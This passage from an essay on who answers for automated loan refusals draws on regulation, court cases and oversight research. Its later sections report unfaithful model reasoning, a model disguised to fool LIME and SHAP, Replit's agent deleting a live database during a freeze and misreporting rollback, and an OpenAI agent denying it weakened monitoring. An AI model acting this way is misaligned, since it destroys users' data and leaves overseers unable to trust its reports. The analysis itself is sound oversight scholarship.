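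On 5 April 2018 SABIS had sent TSB a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. In it, SABIS admitted that some tests were unfinished and relied on confirmations it had received or expected from its own suppliers. According to the PRA, the letter's statements were partly expressions of good intention or expectation, and the suppliers' confirmations contained caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those confirmations critically. He then told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, which he did not attach. The board therefore had his assurance, which rested on those of SABIS and its suppliers, but did not see the caveats.

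Abarca also had reason to be suspicious, because TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform and each move had run into problems. He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the rest. In his favour, he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date, and the PRA accepted that he believed TSB would not migrate until it was ready. It still found his conduct outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

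The PRA fined Abarca for relying too heavily on the supplier's assurances and failing to supervise the outsourcing properly, not for the immediate technical causes, which were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The case is therefore good evidence that naming someone in advance need not mean punishing them for whatever the machine does. It also suggests that if the supplier writes to say that the scanner's error rate is negligible, the head of lending should read the test results and run faint payslips through the scanner herself.

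Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The fine also came almost five years after the failure, and the regulator questioned him rather than the customers who had been unable to reach their money. The PRA had also fined TSB itself £18.9 million, after a discount, in 2022, so naming an individual did not spare the company a penalty.

### Changes to the regime in 2026

The regulators relaxed some of the paperwork in April 2026. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026), a firm has up to six months after a significant change to send revised statements and maps. If several changes occur in that period, it only has to send the latest version. The firm must still keep its own documents up to date at all times. If a bank moved its loans business to a new executive in May and to another in August, the regulator might receive only the August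 version. Anyone investigating a loan refused in June would then need the bank's own dated copies.

The PRA also changed the rules on empty posts. A stand-in could previously serve for up to 12 weeks without approval. Now the firm has 12 weeks to apply, and the regulators then have three months to decide. Some firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks, but the PRA refused because unfilled roles could leave gaps in accountability. Stand-ins must now follow the same conduct rules as approved senior managers.

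Larger changes depend on legislation. A bill to remove some of the regime's more prescriptive requirements had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The PRA plans to consult on reducing the number of roles that need approval before appointment and on reviewing the statements of responsibilities.

These reforms do little to clarify what counts as reasonable steps when a model makes the decisions. The PRA chose not to expand its general guidance on the subject. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the regime has no prescribed senior manager responsibility for AI, so each firm has to allocate it itself. Early in 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expected from senior managers over harm caused by AI. The FCA published examples of good and poor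 practice on 19 October, and LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among the three main subjects. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings left the regulator's expectations largely unclear.

In a November warning about AI agents, the FCA reminded firms that their regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). A firm therefore cannot blame the agent, but its managers still have to work out how much checking is enough. The notice to Abarca gives more practical help to managers who rely on a supplier.

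### The AI Act and California's AB 316

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust its output, override a result and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

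Assessing whether someone is creditworthy generally counts as high-risk, so both articles would matter to the lender if it operated in the EU. The articles were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. The Act also has separate logging duties, which concern the record rather than the choice of person.

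An overseer under Article 26(2) need not be the answerable person. The lender could assign oversight to its two credit officers if they had the training and authority to overturn refusals. Neither article would require those officers, or the head of lending, to explain a refusal to the applicant, so the lender could comply fully without making it anyone's job to answer her questions.

California restricts what a defendant can argue in court. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would cover both the lender and its supplier. The law firm Baker Botts takes the reasoning to be that if a computer cannot be accountable, the people and organisations behind it must answer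 instead.

Under the ban, defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far other parties were at fault. A supplier could not argue that the scanner acted by itself, but it could try to prove that nobody could have foreseen the error. Matthias's premise about foresight can therefore still help a defendant in California. AB 316 also does not specify which person inside a company should explain what happened.

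### A name on every consequential decision

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that a named person own every consequential decision, including earlier ones that make the release of an AI system hard to avoid, such as which tests to run. A record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and the outcome. Everything except the outcome would have to be recorded before anyone acts, because an objection written down later could not have changed the decision. The proposal is mainly for laboratories that build the most advanced AI, but it would also have banks, hospitals and other users keep the same record.

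An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary confirming that the record exists and stating who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. The summary would name an owner who overrode a warning, but only the supervisor would see the challenger's name. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection a challenger needs with the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

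One proposal would give each AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose statement, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date, because an agent may keep running long after the person who set it up has moved to another job. The proposal cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but notes that the figure is rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

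Their approach to punishment is close to the British regime's. A serious failure would lead to a review of how the owner reached the decision, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly would be defensible. They concede that too much personal exposure encourages people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A head of lending could likewise refuse every applicant whose income was hard to verify.

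The proposal is untested as a whole, and the supervisor it relies on does not yet exist. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. A lender that makes 20,000 decisions a month could not have each one challenged separately, and its officers would soon be going through the steps without thinking. It makes more sense to have one person answer for the whole class of refusals and to keep the full record for the few decisions that shape them all, such as buying a scanner or setting the minimum income.

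### An assignment for the lender

The lender could put the arrangement on one page. Joan Pryce, the head of lending here, is fictional, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Item | What the page says |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | All loan refusals in which the model or the payslip scanner played a part, about 4,000 a month |
| Answerable person | Joan Pryce, head of lending, from 4 January 2027 |
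| Earlier refusals | Pryce explains these too, but accepts no blame for them |
| Whom she answers to | The applicant, within ten working days; the ombudsman, on request; the board, every quarter |
| What she can do | Reverse a refusal, change the minimum income, or suspend automatic refusals without asking the board |
| Who must help her | The officer who passed the file gives her own account of it; the supplier answers written questions and hands over its test results |
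| Challenges | Any employee may object in writing to the head of compliance, who does not report to Pryce and keeps the employee's name from her; Pryce replies in writing before she makes the change |
| Compensation | The lender pays |
| Penalties | The board may penalise Pryce only if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps |
| Absence | Her deputy, Martin Hale, takes over on the first day, with the same powers and duties |
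| Expiry | 31 December 2027; automatic refusals stop on that date unless the board has renewed the assignment or named someone else |

When the applicant calls about her van loan, the clerk can now give her Pryce's name. Pryce can compare the paper payslip with the scan, reverse the refusal and explain why the lender trusted the scanner. She also has to ask the officer to explain why she accepted the figure. If the officer had only a few minutes for each file, Pryce will also have to explain why she gave two people that much work.

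## Checking that the named person really had control

According to the page she signed, Joan Pryce can reverse a refusal or suspend the software that produces it, but she and her officers may not control the refusals in practice. What they need is usually called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people endorsed it before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give it two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They first argue that a human presence is not enough, because someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has very little control over it.

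### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman watching a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. She returns to see him serving for the match and turns off the television, sure that he is champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so her belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

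The test is therefore what the system would have done if the facts had been different. The lender's software refused the van buyer when she earned 2,400 and would also have refused her if she had earned 1,400, so in her case the refusal did not track her income. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability. A scanner that misreads one payslip in a thousand might meet that threshold overall, yet if all 20 of a month's misreadings fell among 100 faint payslips, it would be wrong about one in five of those applicants. The lender might solve this without a better scanner by sending faint payslips to a typist, just as a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on roads with separate lanes.

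*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons but fail to follow her wider ones. Pryce's immediate reason is to refuse anyone with a recorded income below 2,000, and the software does exactly that. Her wider reason is to avoid loans that people cannot repay. The software fails to track that reason when it refuses someone with a signed contract for a better-paid job.

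Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap could easily arise at the lender. The supplier knows how the scanner performs on faint print but regards refusals as the lender's business. Pryce has signed for the refusals but may believe that the scanner is nearly perfect. Her signature shows that she knows she will have to answer for them, but she learned nothing about the scanner by signing.

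One objection is that someone can satisfy the tracing condition without exercising any judgement, because a person can be in a position to understand a system and never think about it. Pryce might qualify in a month when she looked at no refusals, and an officer might qualify while passing files unread. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracing is meant to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. They also accept that a person can control an outcome without approving each step. That is a good answer for Pryce, whose judgement goes into setting the minimum income and choosing the scanner. It does not help the officers, because the lender says that an officer reviews every refusal, which is true only if an officer thought about each file.

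### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the software failed. The details below come mainly from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

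The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, quoted the investigators' finding that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking to the operator and had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

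The investigators gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors they listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

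Of these parties, prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis to hold Uber criminally liable. That November, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the driver. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

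In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

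Vasquez only partly fits the description. She could have braked, and watching the road was her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and disabled Volvo's safety systems, so a great deal depended on one person's attention. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A company that can expect its operators to lose concentration, and does little about it, shares the blame when it happens.

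The credit officers are in a similar position, because the scanner is nearly always right. If Pryce wanted to dismiss the officer who missed the 1,400, she would first have to explain why the lender had relied only on that officer to spot it.

### Cigna's claim reviews

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by one of its medical directors, which said the test was "not medically necessary". In March 2023 ProPublica reported that a Cigna system called PxDx compared each claim with a list of the tests the company accepted for each illness. Claims that did not match the list went to a medical director, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

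Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Each denial could be traced to her by name, but if the former employees are right, she exercised no medical judgement in any of them.

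Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the system speeds up payment and that nobody goes without care, because the reviews happen after treatment. But Van Terheyden's appeal does not inspire much confidence in the reviews. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of complaints would not have shown that the denials were right.

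Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He relied on a declaration by a Cigna medical officer, who said that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs believed that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict the company's account of its own records.

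Judge Drozd let the other plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under their insurance plans. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its directors did so by controlling PxDx. Drozd would not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he ruled on what the plans meant but made no finding about how the doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

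Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients and that Cigna file its opposition by 11 January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure still comes from leaked documents and former employees, and no trial has tested it.

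### When the score is already the decision

A related problem arose in European law over credit scoring. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and it argued that it only supplied information and the banks made the decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

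The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose their protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score. The judgment does not quantify "draws strongly". But if an EU lender bought its scores from an outside company and almost never departed from them, that company would probably owe applicants its own explanation, and the lender could not leave all the answering to Pryce.

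Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If such a decision is significant for the person concerned, she can make representations, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act does not specify how many minutes or reversals make involvement meaningful, although ministers can make regulations on this. To show that its officers were meaningfully involved, a British lender would need more evidence of their work than the words "officer review complete".

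### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty software and to blame front-line staff when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm, and then to submit the plan for public approval.

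Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, support his doubts. Article 14 of the AI Act also mentions this tendency. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 46 per cent.

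Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All the doctors could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

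The same bias may apply to advice from people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments with 605 and 904 people in the Netherlands. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The officers might therefore defer to a junior clerk as much as they do to the scanner.

None of these percentages applies to the lender's officers, so the lender has to measure their performance itself. Comparing two numbers is much easier than reading a mammogram, which should help the officers. But nearly a third of the suggestions on the last 40 mammograms were wrong, whereas an officer might go days without seeing a misread payslip, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

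### Testing the lender's officers

Time is the easiest thing to measure. Each officer has 100 files a day, so a seven-and-a-half-hour day without breaks allows 4.5 minutes a file. To find out whether that is enough, Pryce could check 20 files properly herself. If she needed 12 minutes for each, two officers could review only 75 of the 200 daily refusals, and the lender would need six officers to review them all. A very short review time can prove that nobody read the file, but a long one is much weaker evidence that someone did, since the officer may have left the file open while on the telephone.

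Lenders may also point to the override rate, the share of refusals that the officers reverse. Suppose the officers reverse 40 of the 4,000, or 1 per cent. The software may have made 40 mistakes and the officers caught them all, or it may have made 200 and they caught a fifth. Some of the reversals may themselves be mistakes. Pryce should be suspicious if officers reverse nothing for months, but she cannot judge how good they are from the override rate alone.

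To find out, the lender can plant errors. The head of compliance, who does not report to Pryce, takes 50 old applications that the lender rightly approved and gives them invented names, so that no real applicant receives a refusal. She then introduces mistakes that make the software refuse them, such as a misread income or somebody else's debt, and leaves evidence of each mistake in the file. She spreads the files over the month, so each officer gets one or two a day. The officers know that she runs such tests but not which files are hers. She counts an error as caught only if the officer stops the refusal because they found the mistake.

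Suppose the officers catch 12 of the 50 planted files, a detection rate of 24 per cent. With so few files, the 95 per cent confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is wide, running from roughly 14 to 37 per cent. Even at the top of that range the officers would miss more than six in ten, which is enough to refute a claim that they catch most errors. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 280 planted files. The result is also too imprecise to compare the officers. If one caught 9 of her 25 and the other caught 3, the intervals would be about 20 to 55 per cent and 4 to 30 per cent. These overlap, so Pryce should not discipline anyone on that evidence.

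The test also needs some refusals that are known to be correct, because an officer who reversed everything would catch all 50 errors. If the officers also reversed 12 of 50 correct refusals, their 24 per cent would not show that they could tell wrong refusals from correct ones. Comparing the reversal rates for the two kinds of refusal directly checks tracking, because it shows whether the officers' decisions change with the facts.

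The detection rate and the override rate together give an estimate of how many wrong refusals went out. If all 40 reversals of real refusals were justified, and the officers catch 24 per cent of errors, the software made about 167 wrong refusals that month and 127 of them went out. Given the interval on the detection rate, the number that went out could be anywhere from about 67 to 240. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The officers may be worse at noticing something the form has no field for, and auditors can find that out only by checking a sample of real refusals.

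Before giving officers the result, it helps to ask them how many errors they think they caught. More time alone is likely to help officers who know they are rushing, but not those who caught 12 errors and believe they caught 45. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a study of drivers in partly automated cars that similarly combines measurements of behaviour with questionnaires about how much control people felt they had.

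Pryce needs a test of her own, because her page gives her the power to suspend automatic refusals. One morning, without warning the technical staff, the head of compliance can ask her to use that power and count the refusal letters that still go out. At 200 refusals a day, about 27 letters leave every hour, so a three-hour delay would mean 80 more. A successful drill shows that the software stops when Pryce tells it to, but not that she would give the order on a busy day, when it would burden her own department. Her response to past warnings may give some indication of that. If only the supplier can stop the letters, Pryce never had the power she signed for, and the lender must give it to her before holding her to the rest of the page.

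## Deciding what weight to give a system's account of itself

When the van buyer's complaint reaches Joan Pryce, her screen first shows the software's account of the refusal, which gives a recorded income of 1,400, the reason "insufficient income", and the line "officer review complete". To decide how much of this to believe, she can ask whether each statement would have been different if the facts had been different, a question Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked of whole systems. The weight of a statement depends on the probability that the software would produce it if it were true, divided by the probability that the software would produce it if it were false. The line "officer review complete" appears whenever an officer closes a file, whether or not the officer has read it. Both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1, and the line should not change Pryce's mind about whether the review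 took place.

Self-reports can fail in at least four ways. The same fault can corrupt both the decision and the report. An explanation written afterwards may not match what caused the decision. Someone may have tuned the system to look good. The report may leave out whatever the system wasn't built to detect.

### One fault in both the decision and the report

The scanner's misreading went into the log and the reason code as well as the decision. The same thing happened on a far larger scale when the British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls recorded by its faulty accounting system, Horizon. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies her as a static sign. The car's written explanation then reports no obstacles ahead, and engineers who trust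 it look for the fault in the wrong place. In the Tempe crash, the software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a list of that evening's pedestrians compiled from its classifications would have left her out.

Pryce can guard against this by tracing each figure back to where it entered the software. A figure the applicant typed in herself, for example, would be separate evidence from the scan.

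### Explanations that do not match the cause

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez and colleagues call such an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had relied partly on something like a lookup table of rough sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the table.

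In 2025 Anthropic measured how often a model's stated reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the experiment and repeats its design. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with one of six kinds of hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's data. When the model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence of its honesty.

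Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the method, and nobody should apply any of them to a lender's software, but even the higher figures mean that many influences went unmentioned.

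How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Similarly, an AI agent that reviews a loan refusal can often see the earlier decision, and its reasoning may not mention that this decision influenced it.

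People who read only the final answer, which is normally the part a refusal letter corresponds to, learn even less. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Asking a model afterwards why it made a decision may not reveal the reason. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into three models' reasoning as if the models had written them. The models almost always included Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, until an inserted sentence told them to avoid him out of hatred for humans. The researchers then asked why he was missing. Across 50 such questions, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the inserted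 reason 5.1 per cent of the time, Qwen3-235B 17.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B 1 per cent. With milder reasons, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the rates rose to 35.3, 70.9 and 14.2 per cent. When the models didn't acknowledge the inserted reason, they typically gave a respectable but unrelated one, such as wanting a variety of fields. Inserting thoughts is artificial, but the follow-up question resembles one an ombudsman would put to the lender.

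### Systems tuned to look good

These mismatches arose without anyone trying to deceive, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone who wanted to deceive could control the explanation. LIME and SHAP are popular tools for explaining a model's individual decisions from the outside. They take one applicant's data, make many altered copies, run the model on each and fit a simple formula to the results. If changing the income affects the result much more than changing the postcode, the formula gives income a much larger weight. A lender might use such a tool to choose the reason code in a refusal letter.

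The altered copies often look unlike any real applicant. A copy might combine an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job, for example. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to tell copies from real people and used it to switch between two models. If *f* is a model that discriminates and *g* is one that ignores gender, the disguised model *e* works like this:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real applicant, and *g*(*x*) if it looks like an altered copy.

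Real applicants therefore face discrimination, while the explanation tool mostly measures the harmless model. In a test on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, *f* decided purely by gender, yet LIME listed loan payments as a share of income as the main factor for 91 per cent of the test applicants. The disguise worked slightly less well against SHAP. It moved gender out of first place for 85 per cent of applicants, but the disguised model made the same decisions as *f* only 80 per cent of the time, so the disguise also reduced the discrimination.

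Slack and colleagues built these models themselves, so their results don't show how often real lenders cheat. *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence against the attack. But a company with something to hide still has a motive to find a new trick. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test.

A system can also come to look better than it is without anyone planning it. If the lender lets its software choose the reason codes that lead to the fewest complaints, the software will come to favour reasons that people seldom contest, whether or not they are true. Training may have a similar effect on chains of thought. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

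### What the report leaves out

The lender's letters take their reasons from a fixed list of codes. If the list has no code for a faint payslip, that reason will never appear in a letter, and a manager who counts the codes will conclude that faint payslips cause no refusals. Even an accurate log can mislead in the same way, because it contains only the kinds of event its designers thought of.

When language models explain their answers, they leave out some influences more than others. In the newest of these experiments, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions together with clues about what the user would like to hear. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clue might show that the user was conservative. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in material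 that a tool had apparently fetched, such as emails or browsing history. A clue could be a plain summary of the user's views or raw messages from which the model had to infer them.

Gema and colleagues then looked at the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor them. All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue to the preference came through a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when it was implied rather than stated. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and warning the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably remove it. A second AI judge gave higher rates for every model, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

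A lending agent would get most of what it reads, such as bank statements, through tools. The experiment was about opinions, so the effect on loan decisions could be larger or smaller. Still, an agent might see nursery fees in a bank statement, mark the applicant down for having children and never mention it.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He also accused it of fabricating reports and user data to cover this up, according to SFist (2025). In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that when he asked about restoring the database by rolling the project back to an earlier state, the agent said this was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback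 and it worked.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback function that said it covered database changes. Trying the rollback showed that the answer was wrong, without anyone needing to know why. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost his data for good.

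The agent also described the deletion as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". Its admission that it had deleted the database was useful because the user could check that the data was gone. The claim of panic resembles what a person might write after such a mistake, but there is no evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a remedy that works whatever caused the agent to delete the data.

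OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Machines as witnesses

If an employee had given Lemkin the wrong answer about the rollback, a lawyer could have asked her under oath how she knew. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the legal scholar Andrea Roth asks what should replace such questioning when the source is a machine. She begins with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado. US officers arrested him near the Mexican border in 2003, but he insisted he had still been in Mexico. An officer had entered the coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. Lizarraga-Tirado objected that the marker was hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as true. The appeal court agreed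 that a marker placed by a person would have been hearsay, but it treated one placed by a machine more like physical evidence.

Roth thinks this misses an important difference. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they can only believe or disbelieve the marker, so its value depends on the credibility of its source, as with a witness. Human witnesses may lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive. A machine has no dishonest character, but it may produce falsehoods because of its design, give ambiguous output or analyse an event wrongly.

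Some courts and defendants have argued that the real witness is the programmer, whom a lawyer can cross-examine. Roth replies that designing a machine to report events does not make someone a witness to them. In a case about a blood test, the court pointed out that the technicians could only refer to the machine's data. An expert who reads out a machine's result may even give the false impression that someone has examined the machine. Pryce could give the same impression if she told the ombudsman that the applicant's income was 1,400 because the screen showed it.

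Roth's substitutes for cross-examination include letting the other side run the machine with different inputs before trial, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Others include disclosing the program's code where necessary, using inconsistent outputs to discredit the machine, and requiring corroboration for risky machines, as some courts do for accomplice testimony. The van buyer could ask the lender to scan her payslip ten more times. If the scanner read 2,400 on six of them, there would be little reason to trust its original reading of 1,400. Ten more readings of 1,400 would prove less, because the same smudge could cause the same error every time.

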